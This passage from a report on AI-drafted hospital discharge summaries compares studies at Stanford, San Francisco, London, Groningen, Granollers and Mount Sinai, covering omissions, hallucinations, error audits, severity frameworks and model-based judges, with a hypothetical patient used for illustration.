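Grolleau and colleagues compared the workflow with a single prompt that contained all the notes, using the records of 30 Stanford patients. Physicians had picked three key facts for each patient from the human-written summary, and a panel of LLMs judged whether each draft included them. With GPT-4o, the single prompt's drafts included 48% of the key facts and the workflow's included 65%, a difference of about one fact for every two patients. The workflow did better than the single prompt with every model they tried.

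The single prompt may well have missed so much because a model overlooks details more easily when it reads all the notes at once than when it reads them one at a time. Grolleau and colleagues tested the workflow as a whole, so they could not show which step helped. The context window cannot explain the omissions. The median patient stayed five days and had 12 progress notes, and even if these and the admission note had each run to 2,000 words, they would have totaled only about 35,000 tokens. Some key facts may have been missing from the notes, because a doctor can add things to a summary from memory, but that would have limited both methods.

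The workflow did less to prevent wrong statements. Depending on the system, drafts contradicted 10% to 25% of the key facts. One draft said a patient was simply starting apixaban, a blood thinner, when doctors had switched the patient to it from another blood thinner, fondaparinux. A reader of that draft would not learn about the switch or the reason for it. According to the supplement to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, the workflow reduced contradictions with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but with some other models it made no difference or slightly increased them.

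It also cost more and took longer. Grolleau and colleagues plot cost per patient on a logarithmic scale marked at 0.1, 1 and 10 cents, and generation time on a scale marked at 10, 100 and 1,000 seconds.

The cost would be higher for a long stay on a newer model. eWeek gives GPT-5.2's prices as $1.75 per million tokens of input and $14 per million of output. Suppose the summary takes up 700 tokens and the instructions 500:

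| | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt with all 105 notes | 112,500 | 700 | $0.21 |
| One request per note, each rewriting the summary | 238,000 | 73,500 | $1.45 |

The final check and any reasoning the model writes out before it answers would add to the second figure. The stepwise method costs about seven times as much here, mainly because the model rewrites the summary 105 times. But $1.45 is trivial compared with the cost of a three-week hospital stay, and is worth paying if the method catches even a few more important facts.

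It is less certain that the workflow would still catch more with a newer model, because a stronger model may miss less with a single prompt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models that reason before they answer generally scored highest in the Stanford test.

### Errors that the notes already contain

The model cannot check the record against the patient, the pill bottle or the doctor's memory, so a faithful summary of a wrong note will also be wrong. Small and colleagues count copying text among the habits that degrade hospital records, and copies of an error can outnumber its correction. After day 11, Mrs Hale's record might contain one note that cuts her furosemide to 40 mg and four later ones that still list 80 mg. A model that goes by either frequency or date would then choose the wrong dose, and so might a hurried doctor.

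Studies that check drafts against the record can miss errors in the record itself. Four notes support the mistaken instruction "Continue furosemide 80 mg daily", so it isn't a hallucination, and a reviewer who checks the draft against one of those notes would not count it as an inaccuracy either.

One remedy is to show the conflict to a person. *Accurate discharge summary generation using fine tuned large language models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that did this with records from a thyroid surgery department in China. When two entries had the same time stamp but different values, the software kept both, labelled each with its source and flagged the disagreement. That rule wouldn't catch the conflict over Mrs Hale's furosemide, because those entries have different dates. When a dose changes over time, each entry is often correct for its date.

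Other facts never enter the record. Carenzo and colleagues found that doctors rarely noted when they had completed a task, so the model had to infer what remained to be done and was often wrong. Advice that specialists gave by telephone was also often missing. In three of the nine test cases, the reviewing doctor said they would need to ask the treating team because the notes were insufficient. A hospital can improve its drafts by improving its notes, but that means more writing for the doctors the tool is supposed to help.

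### Checks, citations and the clinician

An automatic check can start from the summary or from the record. MedAgentBrief's final step starts from the summary and looks for support in the notes, which can expose a hallucination but not an omission. Li and colleagues instead divided the record into segments, had the model look for each segment's details in the summary, and added whatever was missing, for up to three rounds. That could catch a forgotten nodule. However, their records had at most 2,357 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of the record from the 21-day stay, so the method remains unproven on long records. The same model also wrote and checked the summary, so it may miss a detail both times for the same reason.

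The draft then goes to a clinician. In everyday use at Groningen, clinicians must review and edit the text, but Mehri and colleagues switched off editing for their study to judge the model's unaided work. Stanford e-mailed the drafts to physicians, who were free to ignore them. Imperial's doctors took about ten minutes to evaluate each case, including the questionnaire, and Carenzo and colleagues suggest that showing the source of each statement could shorten this.

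MedAgentBrief already had such links, and Epic added them to its tool after the NYU study. For a stay with 105 notes, a link takes the doctor straight to the relevant one. In a pilot study, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians often reviewed heart failure patients' charts more efficiently, and no less accurately, when they used summaries with links to the source documents. Those summaries also followed a fixed list of questions about heart failure, so the links may explain only part of the improvement.

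A link shows where a statement is supposed to have come from. The model generates the link along with the sentence, so it can cite the wrong note, or one that supports only half of the sentence. A doctor who opens the link will usually notice this, but an out-of-date source is harder to spot. If the draft of Mrs Hale's summary says "Continue furosemide 80 mg daily" and links to the note from day 14, the doctor will find that dose there, copied from before it was changed. To catch the mistake, the doctor has to check Mrs Hale's current medication orders.

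## Other studies in which physicians compared AI and human summaries

Researchers in San Francisco, London, Groningen and Granollers, a town near Barcelona, have run larger comparisons than Stony Brook's. Doctors rated the AI summaries about as highly as the human ones in San Francisco and Groningen, and higher in London and Granollers. In all four places, the doctors judged AI drafts that no clinician had edited.

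### How the four studies were set up

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used 100 randomly chosen stays at the University of California, San Francisco. The model wrote only the narrative part of the summary, mainly the history of the illness and the hospital course. The 22 reviewers were 14 hospitalists, three primary care physicians and five doctors who treat patients in nursing homes. Four reviewers judged both texts for each stay, and the two hospitalists among them also checked the texts against the notes and listed the errors.

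The London trial is the largest of these studies. Goldsmith, Arribas and colleagues published it in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026 as *Clinician Acceptance of Large Language Model–Generated Discharge Summaries*. Imperial College London's page about the trial instead lists the journal as *JMIR AI*, which published Carenzo and colleagues' much smaller development study. The London figures below come from Imperial's page and from *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026), a doctor's summary of the article.

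Twelve doctors who regularly write discharge summaries judged 645 summaries written by GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap version of GPT-4o, and 649 written by clinicians. Each summary came from a different hospital stay, so one group could have had easier patients. With about 650 stays in each group, any such difference should be small if the researchers assigned the stays at random.

Mehri and colleagues took their 292 Groningen pairs from a single week in April 2025. Eight clinicians took part, half of them junior, and two judged each pair. The hospital discharged 1,065 patients that week, but only the 300 with a finalised letter from a doctor could enter the study.

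At Granollers, Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues asked ten primary care physicians to rate the reports on 120 consecutive cases, about two-thirds of them from internal medicine and acute geriatrics. One physician rated each case. The hospital developed the tool with a technology company, INNEX, and some of the paper's authors work there, though the raters had no ties to either.

| | San Francisco | London | Groningen | Granollers |
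|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 100 pairs | 645 AI, 649 human | 292 pairs | 120 pairs |
| Length of stay | 3 to 6 days | Median 3 days | Not reported | Not reported |
| Model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
| Reviewers | 22 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Blinded | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Checked against the record | Yes, by the hospitalists | Yes | No | Not mentioned |
| Completeness of AI summaries | Lower | Higher | Lower | Higher on most items |

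### Overall ratings

Reviewers in San Francisco rated the overall quality of the AI narratives at an average of 3.67 out of 5 and the doctors' narratives at 3.77. They could also pick a favourite or call a tie, and they didn't significantly prefer either the AI's narratives or the doctors'. The spread of the scores implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference in quality from about 0.25 points in the doctors' favour to 0.05 in the AI's. This calculation treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, and an analysis that paired them would probably give a narrower range. A gap of half a point in average quality is therefore very unlikely.

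In Groningen, AI and human summaries both had a median total of 14 out of 15, the sum of scores out of 5 for correctness, completeness and conciseness. Median correctness was 5 for both, while the AI summaries had a lower median for completeness (4.5 against 5) and a higher one for conciseness (5 against 4.5). Adding the scores gives each kind of fault equal weight, although few patients would consider a missing diagnosis and a wordy paragraph equally serious. Most scores were close to the maximum, and Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling effect may have hidden subtle differences.

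The Groningen reviewers also said whether they would trust each summary for routine clinical use. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the human summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. They both rejected nine AI summaries and no human ones.

The London reviewers decided whether they would sign each summary. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with at most minor edits, compared with 70% of the human ones. The 95% confidence interval for this 22-percentage-point gap is about 18 to 26, or somewhat wider if the 12 doctors had different standards. The researchers had tested for noninferiority, which means showing that the AI does not do worse than clinicians by more than a margin fixed in advance. The result went well beyond that. Clinicians had presumably already signed all 649 human summaries, but the reviewers thought that about 195 of them needed more than minor changes.

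Physicians in Granollers gave the AI reports an average of 8.14 out of 10 and the doctors' reports 7.30. The median was 8 for both, but 75% of the AI reports scored at least 8, compared with 51% of the doctors' reports. Only 3.3% of the AI reports scored 5 or less, compared with 9.9% of the doctors' reports, though an AI report received the lowest score, a 3.

Seven of the ten Granollers raters scored the AI higher on average and three scored the doctors higher. Ten coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, although the seven mostly favoured the AI by wider margins than the three favoured the doctors. The raters also knew the source of each summary, which Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues concede may have helped the AI. Of the four results, theirs is the weakest evidence that AI summaries are better, even though the effect looks large.

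### Errors and possible harm

The San Francisco hospitalists produced the most detailed account of what was wrong with each text:

| Average | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions per narrative | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per narrative | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per narrative | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of each error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
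| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Omissions make up about four-fifths of the difference in errors. The difference in hallucinations was not statistically significant. The hallucinations in doctors' summaries may include advice that a doctor remembers from a phone call with a specialist but that nobody wrote in the notes. A reviewer who has only the notes cannot distinguish such advice from an invention.

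Errors in the AI narratives were no more harmful on average than those in the doctors' narratives, but there were more of them. Multiplying the number of errors by their average harm gives about 3.9 for the AI and 2.4 for the doctors. This is a crude measure, but the reviewers also rated the AI narratives worse as a whole, a statistically significant difference that a comparison of only the harm per error would have missed.

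The average harm score for a whole narrative was below 1, the score for mild distress or inconvenience, for both AI and doctors, so the typical narrative was nearly harmless whoever wrote it. The rare serious errors are more worrying. Reviewers gave a score of 4 or more, meaning potential permanent harm, to six errors in the AI narratives and five in the doctors'. Ten of these eleven were omissions, the kind of error a doctor checking a draft is least likely to notice.

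In London, the AI did better than the clinicians on harm ratings. According to Yesil, 26.2% of the AI's clinical summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. For the section on plans and requested actions, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%. Yesil does not explain what a 3 means on this scale, so the numbers cannot be compared with San Francisco's.

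If reviewers approved 92% of the AI summaries and gave 26.2% a harm score of at least 3, at least 18% must have received both verdicts (92 + 26.2 − 100 = 18.2). The reviewers weren't necessarily careless, since a minor edit can fix a dangerous mistake, as when Mrs Hale's furosemide is changed from 80 mg to 40 mg. But the approval rate then measures how much correction a draft needs, and is weak evidence of how safe the draft would be uncorrected. Imperial College London itself warns that the AI summaries sometimes contained incorrect information and that clinicians cannot accept them without review.

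The Groningen reviewers reported no hallucinations, but they did not have the patients' records, so they could have recognised only implausible ones. At the rate found in the San Francisco study, the 292 Groningen drafts would contain about 67 hallucinations. The true number may well have been lower because the drafts were short and came from a newer model, but the study cannot establish that.

In Granollers, doctors' summaries scored significantly higher than the AI's on only one of 13 items, allergies, with an average of 2.69 out of 3 against 2.46. The AI tended to use stock phrases that did not make clear whether anyone had checked that the patient had no allergies. A GP might rely on such a phrase when prescribing penicillin. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues conclude that better prompting alone would not be enough, and that allergy information must come from a verified field in the record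 or carry a flag for the physician to confirm it.

### Why AI summaries were more complete in some hospitals than in others

AI summaries were less complete than human ones in San Francisco and Groningen, but more complete in London, Granollers and Stony Brook. The hospitals differed in too many ways to prove any single explanation, but some explanations fit the results much better than others.

Length of stay explains little of the difference in results. Patients in San Francisco stayed three to six days and the median stay in London was three days, yet the results went in opposite directions. In Imperial's development study, where stays averaged 15 days, Carenzo and colleagues found no significant link between length of stay and doctors' willingness to sign the AI's draft, but with only 48 cases in that analysis, they could easily have missed one.

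A stronger model does not reliably produce a more complete summary either. GPT-4o mini wrote more complete summaries than the clinicians it was compared with, while the stronger GPT-4o, used in Groningen, wrote less complete ones than the clinicians there. The Stony Brook researchers used GPT-5.2, and the better model may still have helped.

The quality of the human summaries is a better explanation for the difference between the Groningen and London results. Two reviewers judged each Groningen summary, giving 584 answers to the trust question for AI summaries and 584 for human ones. About 91% of the answers for AI summaries were yes, close to the 92% approval rate in London. For human summaries, the figures were 98% in Groningen and 70% in London. The Groningen figures measure trust, while the London figures measure willingness to sign a summary after minor edits, so the close match for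 AI summaries is partly luck. But the gap for human summaries is too wide to put down to wording alone.

Some of that gap could come from differences in what the reviewers could check. The London reviewers had the record and could see what a clinician had left out, while those in Groningen had only the two summaries, which gave the doctors' longer versions an advantage. This can't be the whole explanation, because the San Francisco hospitalists had the notes and still found more omissions in the AI's text.

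The choice of cases probably made the Groningen doctors look better than they usually are. Only 28% of that week's patients had a finalised letter. If conscientious doctors finish their letters sooner, or simple cases get finished first, the study compared the AI with some of the hospital's best work. Mehri and colleagues could not compare these patients with the rest and acknowledge that selection bias is possible. For the other 765 patients, the alternative to an AI draft was an unfinished letter or none.

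The way the San Francisco study selected patients may also have favoured the doctors. The researchers excluded patients who had moved between specialties and those with more than about 31,000 tokens of notes. The doctors writing the summaries therefore had less to piece together from other people's notes than Mrs Hale's doctor would have. The exclusions also made the task easier for the model, so their overall effect is hard to judge.

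The other promising explanation is the instructions given to the model. In both studies where the AI was less complete, it was also more concise. Groningen's prompt discouraged routine detail, and even a capable model that follows such an instruction will lose points for completeness. At Granollers, the model had to fill in the hospital's own template, which makes it hard to skip a section. In London, clinicians helped design the prompt, as they did at Stony Brook. However, the Stony Brook AI summaries had fewer omissions than the doctors', and Spangler reports that they were also more concise, so brevity doesn't have to reduce completeness.

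Small and colleagues found that AI-written hospital courses at NYU Langone needed less editing than doctors' to approach a quality standard. The edited AI versions were at least as complete as the doctors' but contained more confabulations, or invented statements.

Finally, the scales measured different things. The San Francisco reviewers gave a general score for comprehensiveness, whereas the Granollers physicians scored 13 sections of the report. The AI's largest gain was in family history, from 1.28 to 1.88 out of 3, which accounts for nearly a quarter of its total advantage across the 13 items. Family history is useful background, but it matters less to a GP than the date of the patient's next scan. None of the 13 items covers discharge medication, pending results or follow-up. In written comments, the raters praised the AI's treatment plans and follow-up advice and criticised some doctors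 for giving generic advice or none, but they did not score these separately.

These studies suggest that AI summaries tend to be more complete where the human ones are poor and where the instructions ask for full coverage. A hospital with good human summaries would probably not see London's result. To separate the causes, researchers would need to run several prompts and models on the same stays and have reviewers with access to the record score the results alongside human summaries of known quality, which none of these studies did.

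### What a physician's rating cannot show

Physicians are right to give clear, well-organised text some credit, because it is easier to use. But good writing can make up for missing or wrong facts in a rating, even though the summary used to care for the patient is still incomplete or wrong. In the San Francisco study, reviewers liked the AI and physician narratives equally, although the AI's had 60% more errors. They found the AI's text more coherent and more concise, which may have offset the errors. Half of the reviewers for each stay had also not searched for errors, so some may have chosen a favourite without knowing about them.

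In Granollers, the raters complained most often about unexplained acronyms in the doctors' reports. They also objected to spelling mistakes and the mixing of Catalan and Spanish. These faults matter because a GP who misreads an acronym may misunderstand the diagnosis, but Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues point out that templates, writing guidelines and a spell-checker could fix many of them. To measure how much of the AI's advantage is due to polish, researchers could have a model tidy up the doctor's report without adding facts and include that version in the comparison.

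Mehri and colleagues suggest that reviewers may recognise a model's writing style and trust it less, which could explain part of the trust gap in Groningen. Their group's earlier study weakens that suggestion somewhat, because clinicians identified most of the AI summaries correctly but trusted them about as much as the human ones.

A scoring sheet may also leave out something the doctor does well. The 13 items in the Granollers study did not cover sensitivity, but in written comments the physicians said the human reports showed more of it in complex cases, such as patients at the end of life.

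The reviewers in the London study were doctors who write discharge summaries, not the GPs who receive them. Hospital doctors can judge whether a summary is accurate enough to sign, but they are less well placed to judge whether a GP could act on it. The Imperial team plans to study next whether GPs find the AI summaries useful and easy to work with.

Even a perfect rating would not show whether patients do better. As at Stony Brook, nobody treating the patients saw the AI summaries, so the summaries could not have prevented a readmission or caused a medication error. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues say that their difference of 0.84 points does not demonstrate that clinical outcomes improved.

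To measure the effect on patients, a hospital would have to send AI-drafted summaries for some of them and human-written ones for others, as the Canadian trial did with its electronic discharge tool. Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 22% of patients normally return within 30 days and better summaries cut that to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, each group would need:

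(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.22 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 6,500 patients

That makes 13,000 patients. Even a two-point reduction may be optimistic. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial if they measured an outcome that depends directly on the summary, such as whether patients like Mrs Hale have their repeat scan within three months or go home on the right dose of furosemide.

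## Counts of errors checked against the medical record

An error audit compares each statement in a summary with the patient's record to find out how often errors occur and which facts they involve.

### How an error audit works

An auditor splits the summary into statements small enough to be either true or false, then looks for evidence of each one in the record. PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, hosts a dataset of 13,070 such statements from the hospital courses of 100 patients, some written by people and some by an LLM. The dataset has three labels: "supported", "not supported" and "not addressed". "Not supported" covers statements that the record contradicts or only partly supports, which are mostly inaccuracies, and "not addressed" covers hallucinations.

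To find omissions, the auditor has to start from the record instead. The Coalition for Health AI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* describes a shortcut called DocLens, which extracts the important facts from a human expert's summary and counts how many appear in the AI summary. Either way, somebody must decide which missing facts matter, so omission counts depend heavily on the auditor's judgement. Reviewers may then rate the potential harm of each error.

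The error rate also depends on the unit. Suppose a model writes this about Mrs Hale:

"Mrs Hale, 81, spent 16 days in hospital with pneumonia and heart failure. CT confirmed pneumonia in the right lower lobe. Continue furosemide 80 mg daily. Heart clinic appointment booked."

The dose is wrong and the appointment is invented. The four sentences contain ten facts: her age, the length of stay, the two illnesses, the CT finding and its location, the drug, the dose, how often she takes it, and the appointment.

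| Unit | Faulty | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Single fact | 2 of 10 | 20% |

None of these rates includes the missing lung nodule. What counts as a single fact, the smallest unit, also varies. Grolleau and colleagues cite research in which some models split sentences into up to 2.6 times as many facts as others did.

### An early audit in a San Francisco emergency department

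Kornblith's team at the University of California, San Francisco, carried out one of the more detailed early audits. They randomly chose 100 emergency department visits from 2012 to 2023 by adults who then went home. The June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each summarised the emergency doctor's note from each visit. Two trainee emergency doctors independently checked every summary against the note and settled disagreements by discussion or with a senior colleague.

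| Share of summaries | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10% | 33% |
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| At least one hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| At least one omission | 50% | 47% |

The newer model made errors less often but left out relevant facts in nearly as many summaries. The task was much easier than summarising a long hospital stay, since a typical note had only about 800 words.

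The 42% figure is partly due to the researchers' use of notes with identifying details removed to protect patients' privacy. GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps with guesses, which account for 15 of its 48 hallucinations. Without them, between 27% and 33% of the summaries would have contained a hallucination. A hospital using complete notes would avoid these errors, but probably not the next most common kind. In 11 cases, GPT-4 invented follow-up with a specialist, much like Mrs Hale's heart clinic appointment.

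A senior emergency doctor rated the potential harm of GPT-4's errors at an average of 0.57 out of 7. Hallucinations had the lowest average (0.42) and inaccuracies the highest (0.70). Only three errors scored 4 or more. The worst, at 6, was a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", which GPT-4 wrote to fill one of the gaps for a patient who had a migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary left out that staff had called an emergency stroke alert, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

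The team did not audit summaries written by doctors, so the 33% figure does not show whether GPT-4 did better or worse than a doctor would have. The later San Francisco study of hospital stays did check doctors' summaries, which had about as many hallucinations as GPT-4 Turbo's but fewer omissions.

Both models are more than three years old, and the evidence on newer ones comes from different tasks. In *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*, blinded reviewers rated AI one-line summaries more accurate and complete than physicians'. They preferred the AI's summary in 50.5% of visits and the physician's in 38.4%. Physicians who used Stanford's tool, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported few hallucinations but some omissions and inaccuracies, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital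 Discharge Summaries*.

*Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports worse results for a GPT-4o tool for breast surgeons. Clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases and found the summary not thorough enough in 45%. The tool retrieved passages from PDF files, so it may have missed facts in passages it didn't retrieve. Together with the Stony Brook result for GPT-5.2, these findings make it likely that newer models hallucinate less than GPT-4 did in 2023. Whether they also omit less seems to depend more on how each tool selects and uses its sources.

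### A framework that weighs errors by severity

A count of errors gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a wrong insulin dose. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to separate errors by how serious they are. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes a product that writes clinical notes. They tested GPT-4 on transcripts of 25 mock GP consultations, and 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements.

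The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they produced over three times as many major errors. The two percentages in the first row aren't directly comparable, because the omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, including remarks no doctor would write down.

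The framework also divides hallucinations into four types. Fabrications (43% of the total) have no basis in the transcript. Negations (30%) deny something the transcript supports, so they resemble what this report calls inaccuracies. Contextual errors (17%) mix up unrelated topics, and causal errors (10%) give a cause that nobody stated. The plan section had the most major hallucinations, which is worrying because the next clinician looks there for instructions.

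The final step uses a risk grid from the certification of medical devices. The grid combines how often an error occurs, from "very low" (under 1%) to "very high" (over 90%), with the harm that could follow, from "minor" to "catastrophic". The harm rating depends on both the severity and the number of patients, so one patient's death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic".

Suppose a wrong dose like Mrs Hale's appears in one draft out of 25 and could cause a severe but short-lived kidney injury. On the grid, its likelihood is "low" and its consequence "considerable". Unlike an average harm score, the grid keeps this error visible. The grid's weakness is the likelihood estimate, because one case in 25 is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 20%, which covers three of the five likelihood bands.

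The instructions also affected the error counts. A revised prompt asked for more detail and important negative findings, and told the model to mark a problem's status as unknown if nobody had mentioned it. Over 25 notes, major hallucinations fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten. GPT-4 made more errors when it first extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, with 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. Stanford's stepwise MedAgentBrief workflow did better than a single prompt, so extra steps can help or hurt depending on what information each step discards.

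Another version had no major omissions. With only 25 notes, though, the true rate could be as high as about 12%, and the team had revised its prompts on the same 25 consultations. Asgari and colleagues conclude that their best versions made fewer errors than earlier studies had found in human notes. Their own comparison with clinicians is more informative, because the clinicians wrote notes from the same kind of transcript. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

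### The Mount Sinai study of a built-in tool

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues audited Epic's IP Insights, a tool already in use, across seven hospitals at Mount Sinai, a New York health system. Yesil Science's blog post *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises their preprint. IP Insights is apparently the same tool as Inpatient Insights, the name used in AMIA's *From Flood to Focus* (2026), a conference abstract from another health system. It summarises the chart for clinicians looking after a patient in hospital, so its output is not a discharge summary, though the task is similar.

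The researchers collected 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters. They built an AI system that split each summary into single facts, or "atomic content units", and checked them for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, tested it against physicians' judgements on five more and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units.

Most of the summaries would have contained at least one flagged statement, although the blog's headline could be read as saying that one in eight contained a hallucination. The detector flagged 11.79% of units, or about seven of the roughly 60 in an average summary. If the flagged units were spread at random, fewer than one summary in a thousand would have had none. Real errors tend to cluster, so the share of summaries with none was probably higher than that.

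A flagged statement isn't necessarily a fabrication, although the blog assumes it is. The detector agreed with the physicians on all but nine of the 295 units in the test (96.95%). If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true hallucination rate could range from about 9%, with all nine being false alarms, to about 15%, with all nine being missed hallucinations. The agreement is also less impressive than it looks, because if about 12% of the test units were hallucinations, a detector that flagged nothing would have matched the physicians 88% of the time. The test covered only five summaries, which is too few to establish how accurate the detector is.

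The three audits can be compared if the rates are converted to hallucinations per document:

| Documents | Published rate | Hallucinations per document |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco emergency summaries | 42% of summaries | 0.48 |
| Notes on mock GP consultations | 1.47% of sentences | 0.42 |
| Mount Sinai chart summaries | 11.79% of single facts | 7.1, as flagged by software |

The first two published rates differ almost thirtyfold, but the documents contained about the same number of hallucinations. The Mount Sinai figure is much higher even after conversion. Mount Sinai's summaries drew on far longer records, and one bad sentence can produce several bad facts. The detector may also have been stricter than the doctors in the other audits. These figures alone don't show that IP Insights is less reliable than GPT-4 was in 2023.

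The tool used an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. A share this low can be reasonable, though Yesil Science calls it cherry-picking. If a long stay produced 500 notes of all kinds, 5.8% would be 29 notes. Those might include every important ward round and specialist review, but they might also leave out the note that mentions Mrs Hale's nodule. The hallucination rate doesn't count omissions, so it can't show whether the tool missed anything important.

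Earlier tools had to be selective about what they read. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an Epic summariser at UC San Diego that could handle only 8,192 tokens, including its answer, and read three types of note. Newer models have far larger context windows and much less need to be selective, so the selection at Mount Sinai may have been more of a design choice.

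The summaries also changed when the tool regenerated them, and only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. New notes may explain some of the changes, but a doctor who has checked one version can't assume that the next is equally sound. Of the clinicians who answered a survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Given the error rate, the rest seem right to be more cautious.

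### Model judges in place of physicians

Physicians can audit only a tiny fraction of AI summaries. An Epic spokesperson, quoted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), said clinicians used the company's patient summaries over 16 million times a month. Checking 1% of these for ten minutes each would occupy about 170 physicians full time. Several teams have therefore tried using other models as auditors.

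One such method is MedFactEval, which Grolleau and colleagues used to compare MedAgentBrief with a single prompt. A jury of ten different models votes on whether an AI summary includes each of three key facts that a physician took from the human-written summary, and separately on whether it contradicts any of them. To test the method, seven physicians judged whether 90 key facts from 30 patients appeared in summaries from two versions of MedAgentBrief.

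The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the GPT-4o summaries, the jury's kappa with the physicians' majority verdict was 81%. A single physician's kappa with the majority of the other six averaged 67%. GPT-4o's summaries contained about 65% of the key facts, so chance agreement would be 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%. A kappa of 81% then means that the jury agreed with the majority on 91% of facts and disagreed on about eight out of 90. A single physician would disagree with the majority on 13 or 14.

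This makes the jury about as good as one physician, though not clearly better, because the confidence interval for the difference in kappa ran from −1 to 29 percentage points. For summaries by another model, DeepSeek-R1, the jury led by only 2 points, and the interval extended to 11 points below the physicians. The evidence there is weaker because the team had set 10 points as the largest shortfall it would accept, although the team reports that the jury passed that test too.

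The physicians tested only the jury's verdicts on whether facts were present, not those on contradictions. A larger problem is that the jury checks only the key facts. If the doctor who wrote the original summary forgot Mrs Hale's nodule, it is unlikely to become a key fact, so the jury won't check for it. An invented heart clinic appointment would also pass if it contradicted none of the three facts. MedFactEval is therefore a good way to compare two systems on facts that doctors care about, but it can't show that a particular summary is safe.

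The University of Wisconsin's grader is broader. A model reads the notes and the summary, then fills in a nine-item scorecard, the PDSQI-9, whose items include accuracy, thoroughness, organisation, usefulness and stigmatising language. The grader flags poor summaries but does not correct them. UW Health uses it to test new tools before clinicians receive them and to monitor those already in use. In November 2026, UW Health announced that any health system could use the software for free through Epic's open-source repository.

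*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with seven physicians as judges of summaries. The best model was OpenAI's o3-mini, given five worked examples. On 40 test summaries, its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.82 with the physicians' scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians had reached 0.87 among themselves. An evaluation took the model 22 seconds and cost about five cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes.

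Those figures support using the judge to rank tools, but they are weaker evidence that it can catch bad summaries. It usually gave the same score as the physicians or one point more. Croxford and colleagues used a form of the correlation that measures consistency, so a judge that added a point to every score could still get a perfect 1. If a hospital flagged summaries that scored 3 or less for accuracy, a summary that physicians would give a 3 might get a 4 and not be flagged. The hospital can correct for this by setting a stricter threshold, but only after checking a sample against its own physicians' scores.

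When several copies of o3-mini discussed and scored each summary together, their scores erred more evenly in both directions than a single judge's, but their correlation with the physicians' scores fell to 0.77. In one case, the single judge detected an event in the wrong place and gave 3 out of 5 for organisation, as the physicians had. In the group discussion, a "harsh" and a "lenient" judge both gave 5, and the model in charge accepted that score. Similar models can miss the same error, so their agreement is not much stronger evidence than one model's score.

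In their lecture *Clinical Practice Enhanced by AI Grand Rounds*, Liao and Chen (2026), two of the study's co-authors, warn of three pitfalls. One is data shift, which occurs when the judge evaluates text unlike the text used to test it. The Wisconsin summaries covered three to five earlier visits and prepared a doctor for an appointment, so a summary of a three-week stay would differ considerably. When the team tried o3-mini on a different task, listing patients' current problems from another hospital's notes, the correlation was 0.71.

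Another pitfall is metric gaming. A developer who keeps revising a prompt until the judge's scores rise may end up with summaries whose scores overstate how much they help doctors. The last pitfall is judge bias, such as a model favoring its own writing. Croxford and colleagues looked for that bias and did not find it. GPT-4o gave its own summaries lower scores than Mistral's Mixtral model did.

If the hospital gives a judge only the notes that the summarising tool selected, the judge can't detect what the tool missed in the other notes.

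### Automated audit of human-written summaries

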